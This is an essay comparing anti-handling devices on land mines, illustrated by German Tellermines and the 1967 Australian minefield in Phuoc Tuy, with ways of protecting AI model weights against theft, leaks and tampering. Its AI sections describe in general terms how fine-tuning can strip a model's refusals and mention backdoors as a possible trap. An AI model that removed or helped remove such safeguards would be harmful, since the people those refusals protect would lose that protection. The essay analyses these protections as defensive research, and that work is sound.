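# Anti-handling devices on mines and tamper-resistance for AI model weights: can a captured asset be made useless or dangerous to its new holder?

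## What a mine and a file of model weights have in common, and how they differ

An anti-handling device is fitted on, in or under a land mine and sets the mine off when someone tries to move or disarm it. Armies use these devices to slow down the soldiers who clear minefields and to stop the enemy from digging up the mines and laying them again. A mine works equally well for whoever holds it, and so do an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that, with a short program, make up a working model. Thieves can copy the file of weights, a trusted recipient can pass it on, and some companies publish theirs for anyone to download. Whether weights can have anything like an anti-handling device depends on some basic facts about mines and files.

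### Anti-tank mines, and why armies lift them

An anti-tank mine is an explosive charge meant to go off under a vehicle. Its fuze, the part that starts the explosion, normally needs far more pressure than a person's step exerts. One British model from the Second World War needed 150 kilograms or more. The Soviet-designed TM-62, which appears to be the type both sides have used most in Ukraine since 2022, usually has a pressure fuze too, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), and soldiers either bury it or leave it on the surface.

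Footsteps don't set off an anti-tank mine, so a person can dig it up and carry it away. Taking a mine out of the ground, whether to clear it or to use it again, is called lifting. Until a vehicle crosses it, the mine works as well as when it was new. Reuse is more tempting when an army needs mines in large numbers. Soviet engineers laid 503,663 anti-tank mines for the Battle of Kursk in 1943, and few armies can make and transport that many. An army that is short of mines can take them from the enemy's minefields at the front line. Republican troops did this in the Spanish Civil War, which is the usual explanation for why anti-handling devices for anti-tank mines were developed.

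A wartime report on the website Lone Sentry describes Axis forces using captured British mines. No traps had been found on these, though a number of the Germans' own Teller mines had them. In Ukraine, video from September 2023 appears to show a drone dropping a TM-62 on a Russian position, and Business Insider's *Ukraine appears to be repurposing powerful Russian anti-tank mines* (2023) treats the mine as a repurposed Russian one. In Militarnyi's *Ukraine Unveils Most Common Russian Mines with Presidential Brigade’s Sappers*, the commander of a Ukrainian engineer platoon said his side had captured many mines.

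An anti-handling device gives a mine a second trigger, which a person can set off by handling the mine. The US Army sorts these devices by the act that triggers them: lifting the mine, disturbing it in any way, removing its fuze, or switching it to safe. An army does not need to fit one to every mine. In a large defensive minefield, perhaps one anti-tank mine in ten has such a device, but the engineers clearing the field cannot tell which, so they have to treat every mine as trapped. Much of the device's value comes from the precautions they must take with mines that don't have one.

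### Weights, and what one can do with them

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A program turns the text so far into lists of numbers and combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The developer's money went into producing the weights, while the program is short and much the same from one model to the next.

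A leading AI model is expensive to train but cheap to run. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens. Reproducing a model takes the data, computing power and know-how that went into it. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which they may be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

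Files of model weights are large, but not as large as the number of weights might suggest. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion weights and takes up 958.52 gigabytes (Willison 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*), but the download is only 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot stores the newer weights at lower precision, using little more than half a byte for each, compared with almost a whole byte in K2. A few ordinary hard disks can hold the files.

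Running K3 requires enough fast memory to hold its weights. In July 2026 a user reported on Moonshot AI's distribution page for K3 that, with sixteen data-centre chips in two machines, the model was ready 13 minutes after a cold start, about eleven of which were spent loading the weights. It then wrote some 17 tokens a second for a single user. *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, estimates that holding the weights would take at least 25 Mac mini computers. A single Mac mini can run a model with 7 or 14 billion weights without a network connection. A captured device can therefore carry a small model but, for now, not one like K3.

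Weights are also easy to alter through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data. A program compares the model's output with the examples it should imitate, calculates which small change in each weight would bring the two closer, makes the change, and repeats this over the whole set of examples. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than the original training, and popular methods such as LoRA reduce the cost further by training a small set of extra numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. Most users fine-tune for harmless reasons, such as adapting a model to legal documents or another language.

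The same procedure can remove a safeguard, which is anything built into a model to stop it helping with harmful tasks. Developers commonly train their models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as changing a model's weights or internal workings in a way that undermines its safeguards. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress refusals, and that fine-tuning for an innocent purpose sometimes weakens them. A model is tamper-resistant if attempts to tamper with it fail or take much more effort than they otherwise would.

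A mine and a file of model weights are both hard to produce and easy to use, and their makers worry because both work just as well for a stranger. They differ in what happens when someone takes them. Lifting a mine leaves a hole in the ground, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A mine also contains an explosive and a mechanism to set it off, whereas weights are data and do nothing when moved. Any reaction has to come from the hardware that stores them, the software that reads them, or the way the weights respond to further training. A lifted mine will be used as a mine again, while stolen weights may become the starting point for a rather different model.

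### Four ways to a new holder

The new holder is whoever has the mine, device or weights after the original owner loses control of them. The protections the owner could have used for the weights depend on how the new holder got them.

The owner has the most options against theft from a server, because until the theft the owner controls every machine on which the model runs. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can isolate weights on secured servers as a single digital object, which it cannot do with the know-how in its researchers' heads. RAND noted that the file's size helps, because terabytes are hard to move out of a building unobserved, and that most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file and can use an interface that resists copying. The owner can also encrypt the weights, so that a stolen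 file is useless without the key, and run them under confidential computing, in which a part of the chip keeps its memory encrypted and lets a remote party verify what it is running.

A leak by an authorised recipient is harder to deal with because the owner has deliberately given them a working copy. By 2024, RAND counted one leading model, or two on a looser count, that had leaked irretrievably, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral. An owner can choose recipients carefully, bind them by contract, and mark each copy so that a leak can be traced to its source. These measures may discourage leaks, but they don't affect a file once it has leaked. For stronger protection, the owner must let recipients run the weights without being able to read them, which again requires encryption and hardware that the owner trusts.

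A captor may also take a device that stores the model weights, such as a drone, a robot or a phone. If the device has to work without a network, it must contain everything needed to run the model, including any key. The captor can examine it closely and take as long as necessary. The available protection is largely physical. The maker can encrypt the storage and add a tamper response, an automatic reaction to physical intrusion that usually erases the secret keys. The maker can also put a trap in the device, as with a mine. A remote command can erase the weights if the captor has not cut the radio link.

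Deliberate release rules out nearly all of this. Once Moonshot published K3, developers could download, modify and host it themselves, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026) had explained beforehand, and NVIDIA has since released its own compressed version. RAND concluded that guarding particular copies of a public model has no value. A licence can still set terms, as K2's did by requiring very large commercial users to display the model's name, but it restrains only people who mean to comply or who fear a lawsuit. Hossain and colleagues observe that the maker of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, cannot impose a defence while others fine-tune it or repair the result. Any protection must therefore be in the weights on the day of release.

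Protection of that last kind also stays with a stolen, leaked or captured file after every safeguard around it has failed. This explains much of its appeal to researchers, who have proposed dozens of such defences in the past several years.

### Three aims

"Protecting an asset against capture" can refer to any of three aims, and an argument for one often gives little support to another.

An owner may want to harm the new holder, as an anti-handling device does. The harm to one soldier is meant to deter the rest. The counterpart for weights would be a file that damages the computer that loads it, or a model with a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions and spoils the thief's work.

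The owner may instead want the asset to stop working. Human Rights Watch lists several types of mine used in Ukraine that deactivate themselves, and others that self-destruct; one version of an American artillery-delivered mine destroys itself within 24 hours, and another after a longer time. Encrypted weights are similarly useless without their key. A model designed to lose its abilities when someone tries to retrain it would also become useless, if the design works. A model that keeps refusing harmful requests whatever its new holder does is a partial case, because it remains useful for other purposes.

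The remaining option is to leave the dangerous part out from the start. The United States gave Ukraine Claymore mines, which spray fragments in one direction when an operator fires them, without the tripwire fuzes that would have let a victim set them off. Hossain and colleagues call the corresponding approach to models "ignorance-based", because the model lacks the harmful knowledge rather than having it and refusing to share it.

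A soldier who gets past a trap has a complete mine, and a thief who finds the decryption key has a complete model. But someone who holds a weapon without its tripwire fuze, or a model trained without the dangerous material, still has to get the missing part elsewhere. How hard that is varies a good deal.

### Four conditions

Anti-handling devices work under conditions that are easy to overlook because a mine in the ground often meets them. One can ask whether any captured asset meets the same conditions.

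1. Does the holder have only one copy? The mine that explodes during lifting is gone, and frequently so is the person who was lifting it. Nobody gets a second attempt at the same mine. With identical spares, a holder could afford to fail until something worked.

2. Does reuse require handling it? To lay a mine somewhere else, a soldier must first take it out of the ground, which is the very act that sets off the device. Clearance is another matter. Armies push heavy rollers through minefields or set off explosive charges across them, and nobody touches a mine. The enemy then has a lane to drive through, but no mines to lay.

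3. Is a wrong move costly, and impossible to undo? In June 2010 an Allied bomb from the Second World War, with a fuze built to explode on removal, killed three German disposal experts in Göttingen and wounded six other people while the team was preparing to make it safe. They were specialists, and they had 65 years of accumulated knowledge about such bombs behind them. A trap that cost its victim an afternoon would deter hardly anyone.

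4. Is the trap beyond safe study or removal? During the Blitz some German bombs had an anti-removal device underneath the ordinary fuze, where disposal crews had great difficulty telling whether it was present. That sort of advantage tends to shrink. A crew that recovers one specimen intact can work out a procedure, and the procedure may then serve for every trap of the same design. Specimens do turn up: the trap that most often came into the hands of the Ukrainian engineers whom Militarnyi filmed was itself an anti-lift device, the Russian ML-8.

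## German anti-tank mines and the Spanish Civil War

The Spanish Civil War began in July 1936, when Nationalist rebels rose against the Republican government, and ended with the government's defeat in 1939. Germany and Italy armed the Nationalists, the Soviet Union armed the government, and both sides used anti-tank mines. According to the usual account, anti-handling devices for anti-tank mines came about because Republican troops lifted Nationalist mines and used them against the Nationalists.

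The account is repeated without a source, and its two claims need separate evidence. The first is that Republican troops lifted and reused Nationalist mines. The second is that designers, presumably German, added anti-handling devices because of this. If both are true, the devices began as a response to an actual loss. Otherwise, they may have begun as a precaution or for some purpose that had little to do with reuse.

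### The evidence from Spain

Foreign armies treated the war as a trial of new weapons. Juntunen (1990), in *U.S. Army Attaches and the Spanish Civil War, 1936-1939*, quotes Hermann Göring's testimony at Nuremberg that he sent aircraft and anti-aircraft guns to Spain to see whether they were adequate, and kept rotating his men so that more would gain experience. German officers were therefore well placed to notice if the enemy was reusing mines and to tell the designers at home.

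Juntunen worked from the reports that American military attachés sent to Washington, which covered both sides' tanks, including their armour thickness, as well as anti-tank and anti-aircraft guns. Juntunen's chapter on the ground war does not mention mines. The closest it comes is a comment by an attaché in Paris that anti-tank weapons worked best when combined with obstacles. The omission counts only slightly against the usual account, because the attachés missed a good deal. The one in Spain rarely sent technical information, and his colleague in Berlin reported that the Germans guarded everything about their combat experience in Spain as a state secret.

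Troops did reuse other captured weapons. Citing the historian Jesús Salas Larrazábal, Juntunen reports that by October 1938 the Nationalists had taken 41 Soviet tanks into their own army. The Republicans seem to have made little use of captured German and Italian tanks, which had thin armour and light guns. Historians estimate that the Soviet Union sent 900 to 1,000 tanks to Spain, and Germany and Italy no more than 200, so the Nationalists had a much stronger reason to lay anti-tank mines. The Republicans may have found many of these mines, but they had less need of them because they faced fewer tanks.

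The mines may not even have been German. In *German mines and Spanish Civil War*, a thread on an ordnance forum, a collector writing as BMG50 asked whether Germany had tested its mines in Spain. Another member doubted that anyone had used the Tellermine, Germany's standard anti-tank mine, in that war. That member wrote that the 1929 model was too rare and that production of the 1935 model did not begin before 1938. The post is weak evidence because it gives no references, and Germany reportedly ordered about 61,000 of the 1929 model, too many to call it rare. But if the post is right, the mines in the story were of another make, and their loss would have given German designers less reason to change their own.

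Another difficulty is that the losses may have been small. Youngblood (2002), in *The Development of Landmine Warfare*, found that land mines were not widely used until the Second World War, and that earlier armies typically used fewer than a hundred to secure a defensive position. If Spanish minefields were that size, a raiding party could have taken a small but useful number of mines, but an army could not have relied on capture for its supply.

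### A socket that may be older than the war

The Tellermines take their name from the German word for a plate. *The Origins of Military Mines* (Schneck, 1998) dates the first of the series, the Tellermine 29, to 1929. A 1935 model replaced it, and others followed in 1942 and 1943. The U.S. War Department's *German Tellermines* (1943) describes the 1935 model as having two threaded sockets besides the place for the main fuze, usually one in the side and one in the bottom. Either could take a secondary fuze as an anti-handling device.

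If the sockets were part of the original design, Germany had provided for anti-handling devices before anyone in Spain had a mine to lift. But the War Department was describing the mines as they were in 1943, and the manufacturers could have changed the casing by then. The production date given on the collectors' forum would even have left them time to learn from Spain. A spare socket could also have had another purpose. The bar-shaped Riegelmine 43, a later German mine, had three. The German engineer von Tresckow (1978), in *Land Mines*, explains these as wells for other ways to set off the mine, while the U.S. War Department's *Handbook on German Military Forces* (1945) lists them as being for anti-handling.

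The Tellermine 29 came seven years before the Spanish Civil War, and some modern descriptions give it two spare sockets for anti-handling devices. The War Department's handbook describes the later Tellermines as "fitted for anti-handling devices" but has no such remark for the 1929 model. That may be because American intelligence knew less about the older mine; in July 1943 it was still calling the 1935 model Tellermine No. 1.

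Schneck, an American military engineer, compiled a table listing the first prototype, first production and first combat use of each kind of mine and fuze. For anti-handling devices, the three columns contain only two entries, Germany in the 1930s and Germany in the Second World War, so the later entry could refer to production or combat use. Neither entry mentions Spain.

Schneck also records that German aircraft scattered small "butterfly" bombs with anti-disturbance fuzes over Poland in September 1939. The Spanish war had ended only that spring, so German engineers must have been working on such fuzes during the war, if not earlier. The fuzes made it dangerous to clear the bombs from enemy territory, so German designers evidently had reasons to use anti-handling devices other than the theft of their anti-tank mines.

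The idea of booby-trapping objects is far older. Roy and Friesen (1999), in *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines*, quote a Union soldier in the American Civil War who complained that one could not tip over a barrel without finding a string attached to a shell. Schneck dates mechanical booby traps to China in 1277. At most, the war in Spain could have prompted armies to apply a familiar idea to the anti-tank mine.

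Several historians who might be expected to mention such an influence do not. Roy and Friesen, two Canadian defence researchers, discuss British manuals of the 1930s and the mines that tribesmen used on India's frontier, but not Spain, although they drew heavily on Mike Croll's *A History of Landmines* (1998). Von Tresckow's account of German mines also omits Spain. These are all short treatments of a large subject, so the omission proves little.

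The war in Spain probably did not prompt the invention of the devices, but it may have led the German army to make more of them or use them more often. Nothing cited here documents either effect. A dated German drawing of the 1935 mine, an order for secondary fuzes, or a report by Spanish army engineers on mines lost to the enemy would help settle the question. Besides Croll's book, a historian might start with Russel Stolfi's study of mines as barriers (1972), Wolfgang Fleischer's *Deutsche Landminen* (1997) and Youngblood's later book on mine warfare (2006).

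### From optional fuzes to built-in ones

Designers of early anti-tank mines worried mainly about wasting them on soldiers. Von Tresckow describes several mechanisms meant to keep a mine from exploding if a soldier ran across it. The 1935 Tellermine weighed about 9 kilograms, more than half of it explosive, and went off under a load of 190 kilograms at the centre or 100 at the edge. Requiring such a heavy load saved the mine for tanks, but it also made the mine easy to steal.

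The spare sockets were a cheap remedy. The factory made every mine alike, and the soldiers who laid them decided which ones to trap. Germany kept the sockets even as it simplified almost everything else. Brass was scarce, so a plainer fuze replaced the original, and a later model had a simpler pressure plate. All four models that the War Department described in 1943 had both sockets. On one of them, the factory pressed the base plate on without aligning it, so the position of the lower socket varied from mine to mine. This was apparently a by-product of fast manufacture, but it meant a clearance team could not be sure where the lower socket was.

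In 1943 Germany introduced the T.Mi.Z.43, a main fuze with a built-in anti-handling device, so soldiers no longer had to add one in the field. Unscrewing the mine's pressure plate to reach the fuze detonated the mine. The fuze fitted the 1935, 1942 and 1943 Tellermines, and nobody could tell from outside whether a mine contained it or the ordinary kind. The T.Mi.Z.43 reacted to attempts to disarm the mine, whereas the optional secondary fuzes could react to lifting.

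The Italian firm Pignone made two versions of a mine in a casing of Bakelite, an early plastic. The casing was supposed to defeat metal detectors, though the fuze contained enough metal for a sensitive one to find. The soldier who laid the mine armed it with a key and took the key away. According to von Tresckow, only that fuze's own key could disarm it. Capturing one mine and its key would therefore not have helped an enemy disarm another.

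Pignone's design is the closest of these to an encrypted file of weights, because its protection depends on a key the new holder does not have. Unlike an encrypted file, though, an armed mine works without the key. As von Tresckow describes it, the key controlled only disarming, so a soldier willing to carry an armed mine might still have been able to move it.

Armies also laid anti-personnel mines, which a footstep or tripwire sets off, among anti-tank mines to protect them. Von Tresckow explains that metal detectors had made ordinary anti-tank mines easy to find, so some countries mixed in anti-personnel mines with little or no metal, partly to prevent later removal. While an anti-handling device protects the mine it is attached to, an anti-personnel mine makes the ground around it dangerous and may injure an engineer before they find anything to lift.

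Gunfire could do much of what anti-handling devices did. Roy and Friesen judge that in the First World War machine-gun fire over a minefield was enough to deter clearance, and they note that German minefields in the next war were almost always covered by fire. Booby traps are most valuable where a minefield is unguarded, as in Germany's retreat across North Africa. German troops there scattered mines and booby-trapped them indiscriminately. According to an official American history that Roy and Friesen quote, this "delayed the advance more effectively than pattern mining could have."

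### How clearance teams adapted

The Allied armies in North Africa had to remove tens of thousands of enemy mines. The U.S. War Department's *Methods of Clearing Minefields* (1943) compares the methods they tried, using figures from Allied sources. Each working party had at most five men. In one method, the men lifted the mines by hand and carried them to a dump. In the others, they attached cables and dragged the mines into a pit from a distance, about 100 yards in the single-cable method. They then blew up the collected mines.

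| Method | Mines lifted | Mines per man per day | Ground | Reported casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting by hand | About 80,000 | 60 | Rough, with average undergrowth | None |
| Dragging mines in on single cables | 60,000 to 70,000 | 30 | Average | None |
| Dragging six mines at once | About 50,000 | 45 to 50 | Smooth sand | None |
| Dragging a larger bunch together | 3,000 to 4,000 | 25 | Even | None |

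That makes roughly 200,000 mines without a reported casualty, a total good enough to call for some suspicion. These are round numbers from wartime, and the War Department did not say how many of the mines had anti-handling devices or whether the teams were under fire. According to Roy and Friesen, mines in the same campaign killed or wounded a great many soldiers and took up so much of the engineers' time that other work suffered.

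The 80,000 mines lifted by hand are the more surprising figure, since the men were standing next to them. According to a footnote, the teams would "of course" have neutralised any booby traps beforehand, so the result is little evidence of how dangerous the traps were to somebody careless. It suggests that trained men with enough time could find and neutralise them, as one would expect once an army has studied the enemy's designs.

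With cables, a team could drag mines out from 100 yards away. If a mine exploded, the trap had worked as designed but hurt no one, and the team lost some cable and a few minutes. However, this was slower than lifting by hand. A man dragging mines on single cables cleared 30 a day, half as many as a man lifting them by hand, even though the ground was somewhat easier. Dragging six at once made up much of the difference, but the War Department recommended it only for smooth ground.

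Teams could also destroy a mine where it lay by setting off explosive against it. This method became standard advice, although the War Department gave no totals for it. *Foreign Mine Warfare Equipment* (1971), a manual from the US Departments of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, tells soldiers not to lift by hand any anti-tank mine they cannot positively identify, even after a thorough search. They should take cover and pull the mine out or, for the greatest safety, blow it up in place.

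An anti-handling device deters a commander only if he minds losing the people he sends to remove it, and some commanders passed the danger to others. In 1862 the Union general George McClellan, furious at Confederate booby traps near Yorktown, Virginia, announced that he would make prisoners remove them.

It took designers decades to counter clearance from a distance. Schneck dates the first electronic anti-handling device built into a mine to Italy in 1980. Electronic fuzes can combine several kinds of sensor, and may be able to distinguish a person's touch from the blows of a clearance machine or the blast of an explosive charge. A mine with such a fuze could survive a good deal of mechanical clearance and still explode when an engineer tried to pick it up. These fuzes cost money, however, and von Tresckow noted that even simpler sensing fuzes, which offered some protection against metal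 detectors in the Second World War, were very expensive.

### Denying reuse and slowing clearance

An anti-handling device can slow clearance and keep the enemy from reusing the mines. It can do no more than delay an army that only wants a lane for its tanks, because that army can blow up the mines without losing anything. But an army that wants to lay the mines again has to remove them intact, and the device can destroy them in the process.

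The Allies in North Africa mostly wanted to get through the minefields. They piled up the mines they had lifted and destroyed them, though as far as anyone knows the large majority would still have worked. Anti-handling devices were only a small part of the reason these mines were not laid again. The Allies were well supplied and probably had more important work than sorting enemy mines.

German commanders seem to have thought mainly about delaying the enemy. Before the battle of El Alamein in 1942, Erwin Rommel laid some 500,000 mines, 96 per cent of them anti-tank mines. Roy and Friesen quote his wish that clearance proceed "at the slowest possible speed". He regretted that infantry could walk over most of his mines without danger, but the passage does not mention theft.

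According to Roy and Friesen, the British, by contrast, made no provision for booby-trapping their anti-tank mines and laid few anti-personnel mines, so German tank crews could get out and clear lanes in front of their own vehicles. Axis forces also laid captured British mines. Booby traps might not have prevented this reuse, because the British often failed to cover their minefields with direct fire, which would have made them easy to plunder in any case, and Rommel was short of supplies.

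Whether an enemy takes captured mines for its own use depends at least as much on how badly it needs them as on the trap. A well-supplied army may leave them alone even if they are safe, while an army with nothing else to use against tanks may accept losses to get them, as the Viet Cong later did in Vietnam. If the usual account of Spain is true, the Republicans were closer to the second case, at least in the places where they faced tanks and had no mines of their own.

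### Why one trapped mine in ten can be enough

Fitting anti-handling devices to perhaps one mine in ten works because the clearance team spends time on every mine it suspects of having one, while the defender pays only for the devices.

The North African figures roughly illustrate how much labour the fear of traps could add. In a field of 1,000 mines, the defender might fit 100 with anti-handling devices. Lifting the mines by hand would take about 17 man-days, but if the fear of traps made the team drag out every mine on a single cable, the work would take about 33. The extra 16 or so man-days would be the same with 500 traps, provided that the team could not tell where they were. The extra labour could be higher or lower in practice, because the hand-lifting rate may already include some searching for traps and the two methods were used on different ground.

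This works only if a trapped mine looks like any other, since a distinctive casing would have shown the enemy which mines were safe to lift. The German design suited this well. Every Tellermine the Americans described in 1943 had sockets for anti-handling devices, so any of them might be trapped, and the lower socket was out of sight. With the T.Mi.Z.43 fuze, even a thorough inspection of the outside did not reveal whether a mine was trapped.

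The enemy must also know that some mines are trapped, because a secret device may kill the first engineer who meets it but won't slow down engineers who haven't heard of it. When the War Department circulated its description of the Tellermines to protect American soldiers, it also ensured that they would approach each mine slowly, which was much of what the Germans wanted from the device.

Armies had used the same sort of doubt before. The Confederates sometimes laid dummy mines, and after real ones had injured some Union cavalrymen, the rest refused to go on until someone had swept the road. A British manual of 1936 recommended dummies to "increase the apparent size of a minefield". Such a bluff needs enough real explosions to stay believable. A team that lifts several hundred mines in a row without finding a trap will probably become less careful, and the defender then loses the delay even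 though the devices are still there.

This kind of bluff is hard to use with model weights. A developer cannot trap one copy in ten and leave the new holder guessing about the rest, because the copies of a released file are normally identical and examining one is the same as examining them all.

Fitting anti-handling devices to only some of the mines is also a poor way to deny reuse. When a team drags the mines out from a safe distance, many of the trapped ones explode, and most of the remaining mines are sound. Some may still be dangerous. The American manual of 1971 warned of delayed fuzes and of devices hidden inside the mine. But a determined enemy would end up with perhaps nine-tenths of the field. To prevent the enemy from taking the mines, the defender would have to trap nearly all of them and guard the field as well.

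## The Australian minefield in Phuoc Tuy, 1967: mines with anti-lift devices that were reused anyway

In May 1967 Australian army engineers laid a minefield of more than 20,000 mines in South Vietnam and fitted anti-lift devices to about half of them, perhaps more. The Viet Cong, the communist-led guerrillas the field was meant to hold back, lifted thousands of the mines and laid them again in the path of Australian patrols. A unit log, testimony from engineers and local histories from the Viet Cong side document the case unusually well.

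The mines were American M16 anti-personnel mines. Once triggered, an M16 sprang out of the ground and burst between knee and waist height. According to Lockhart's *The Minefield* (2007), it usually killed anyone within 25 metres. Lifting an M16 was more dangerous than lifting an anti-tank mine, because a person groping for it in the dark could set off the mine itself before disturbing the device underneath. But an M16 was easier to carry away, because it weighed only about 3.5 kilograms, much less than a Tellermine. The anti-lift device had the same purpose under either kind of mine, so its failure here is relevant to both.

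### A fence in place of soldiers

The 1st Australian Task Force moved into Phuoc Tuy, a province east of Saigon, in 1966. It had about 4,500 men, including two infantry battalions, and Palazzo, in *Meeting the Needs of War*, calls its shortage of troops a critical impediment for its first two years there. Brigadier Stuart Graham, who took command in January 1967, wanted to cut off the Viet Cong units in the jungle from the villages and rice fields in the middle of the province.

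The 5 RAR Association's *Interdiction in the East, the Horseshoe and the Fence*, by Robert O'Neill, then the intelligence officer of one of the two battalions, explains the decision to lay the minefield. The boundary was nearly 12 miles long. Sealing it with patrols would have tied down the whole task force, and the patrols would have been out of artillery range unless the force built another base. Graham decided on a barrier from a hill called the Horseshoe to the coast, about 11 kilometres away. It had two belts of barbed wire roughly 100 yards apart, with mines between them.

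O'Neill wrote that the barrier would be formidable "provided that it was patrolled daily" to look for breaches. South Vietnamese government troops were to patrol the inner side, and police were to man the gaps that farmers used to reach their fields by day. Machine guns on the Horseshoe and at two government posts covered the wire. Anzac Portal's *Dangers of patrolling during the Vietnam War*, a page from the Australian veterans' department, also lists task force troops among the intended guards. During construction, Australian platoons protected the fence every night, partly because the Viet Cong might steal the materials.

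The planners had in mind convoys of oxcarts carrying rice. A convoy could hardly get through the wire and mines, and helicopters and armoured vehicles would soon catch any that did. O'Neill conceded that one person moving stealthily might cross at night. This weakness was tolerable in a barrier against carts, but serious if that person wanted to take the mines.

The Australians already had evidence that the Viet Cong could use such mines. On 6 April, before the engineers had laid the field, an American jumping mine killed a private in a fencing party. The company commander believed the Viet Cong had planted it there because the fence was coming that way. The next day a second mine on the same line fatally wounded a platoon commander.

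### One damp detonator

The anti-lift device was a hand grenade under the mine, with a switch that fired it when someone lifted the mine. The engineers' operations log for 25 May 1967, quoted by Anzac Portal, records 1,348 mines laid that day. The running totals were 2,088 mines with anti-lift devices and 1,148 without, so about 65 per cent had one. Lockhart puts the share at about half. Both figures may be right, because the log covers only the first 3,236 mines, about a sixth of the final number, and the engineers may have fitted fewer devices as they hurried to finish. Either share is far above the one in ten that may be enough to slow a clearance team.

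Sources disagree on how many mines the engineers laid:

| Source | Mines laid |
|---|---|
| McQueen, in *Minefield*, a historian's review of Lockhart's book | 20,292 |
| 7 RAR Association's *The Minefield* (2026), a description of the same book | 20,292 |
| *Command Blunder That Killed 60 Aussie Soldiers, 1967*, a press report reposted on a forum | 21,048 |
| Human Rights Watch, in a study from 1997 | 30,000 |

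The first three figures are close enough for this report. The figure of 30,000 is an outlier and probably wrong, so the accompanying statement that the Viet Cong lifted 10,000 mines is also somewhat doubtful.

Tim McCombe, president of an Australian veterans' federation, wrote in *Letters and Commentary* (2008) that the anti-lift devices made laying the mines much more dangerous, and that the engineers had not trained with the M16 mine before they arrived in Vietnam. Three accidents during the laying killed five engineers and wounded six. Lockhart gives a total of about 13 casualties.

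The Viet Cong usually worked at night, and at first they did not know why so many mines exploded when lifted. According to Lockhart, about 30 lifters died in these attempts. According to the histories of Long Dat, the district around the minefield, the comrades of a combat engineer named Hung Manh gave him ceremonial drinks before he left because they did not expect him back. He lifted a mine, and the grenade beneath it failed to explode because the detonator was damp.

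The guerrillas could now study the mechanism. They worked out how to deal with it and taught the method to local fighters and many other villagers. According to Australian records, by the night of 28–29 May, three days after the log entry, someone had lifted mines from the southern part of the field, including some with anti-lift devices. Lockhart gives no date for Hung Manh's escape, but the engineers were laying the field during May, so the guerrillas took a few weeks at most, and possibly only days, to get from their first attempts to a method they could teach.

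Hung Manh's story comes from histories written by the winning side and reads like a heroic legend. But Australian records, which do not depend on his story, confirm that the lifters had learned to take mines with anti-lift devices while the engineers were still finishing the field, or very soon afterwards.

### What the lifted mines did

According to Lockhart, as many as 2,000 M16s had reached the Viet Cong's district committee by August or September 1967. The guerrillas used some to protect their bases in the Long Hai mountains and laid others where they expected Australian patrols to walk or rest. Villagers watched the patrols, which helped the guerrillas choose these places. On 21 July 1969, a platoon had stopped for a morning break when its commander stepped on a mine beside his own pack. That mine and a second one killed two Australians and wounded 23 men.

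Lockhart conservatively estimates that M16 mines from the minefield killed 55 task force soldiers and wounded some 250 between May 1967 and November 1971. Honest History's *What wars do to soldiers* (2017) quotes the fuller version of the estimate, which counts five New Zealanders among the 55 dead and adds 42 other allied soldiers and civilians killed and 172 injured, most of them Vietnamese. From May 1969 to May 1970, these mines caused more than half of the task force's casualties.

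Nobody could trace every mine to its source. The deaths on the fence line suggest that the Viet Cong had some American jumping mines before the Australians laid theirs. According to a 1969 US Marine order cited by Human Rights Watch, 90 per cent of all enemy mine and booby-trap components were of American origin. But virtually all of the task force's M16 mine casualties occurred in the district around the minefield, which supports Lockhart's attribution. Some of the 55 may have died from mines obtained elsewhere, but the great majority of the mines probably came from the field.

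The guerrillas also copied the idea of the anti-lift device. Robert Earl, an Australian engineer quoted by Anzac Portal, recalled that they put their own grenades under mines they had relaid. An engineer who had made the mine safe would set off the grenade by lifting the mine.

### Why the devices did not keep the mines in the ground

The device would have been fairly effective against people unfamiliar with it. Suppose that 65 per cent of the mines had one and that every device worked. A lifter who chose mines at random and didn't know about the devices would have had about a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first lift and a 12 per cent chance of surviving the first two. On average, the Viet Cong would have gained roughly one mine for every two lifters they lost.

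They instead gained 2,000 mines for about 30 deaths, or some 67 mines per death. The comparison is rough because the 30 deaths come from the early experiments and others may have followed. But even with 300 deaths, they would have gained more than six mines per death, over ten times the rate for lifters working blind. Training is the obvious explanation for most of the difference. More anti-lift devices would have killed more of the first lifters but done much less to stop people who had learned the method.

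The method worked across the field because the engineers had used one standard device. With so many in the ground, the Viet Cong were likely to find a dud eventually. If only one in a hundred was faulty, the 2,088 devices in the log would have included about twenty duds, and just one person had to find a dud and return safely. A mixture of devices would have made one survivor's knowledge less useful, but it would also have complicated the laying for engineers who were already short of training.

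The same kind of device failed elsewhere in Vietnam. In August 1969 the US Army's Mine Warfare Center reported that a captured North Vietnamese fighter had described how he lifted M16 mines fitted with it. Human Rights Watch quotes the centre's conclusion that such procedures had given the enemy "hundreds of mines". It is unclear whether the fighter's method came from Phuoc Tuy or was worked out separately. Once someone discovers a method, it can spread without further risk to them, as methods for removing the safeguards from AI models do.

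Even a trained lifter needs time at each mine, but in Phuoc Tuy few people interrupted the lifters. Brigadier David Buring, a former engineer officer who reviewed Lockhart's book, wondered why the lifters, who "were remarkably exposed", "were not challenged". McCombe reports that when the Australians eventually cleared the field, they found Viet Cong bunkers in the middle of it. Colonel Sidney Berry, an American brigade commander in Vietnam, had warned in a report on 1966 and 1967 that a minefield without cover would supply the enemy with mines.

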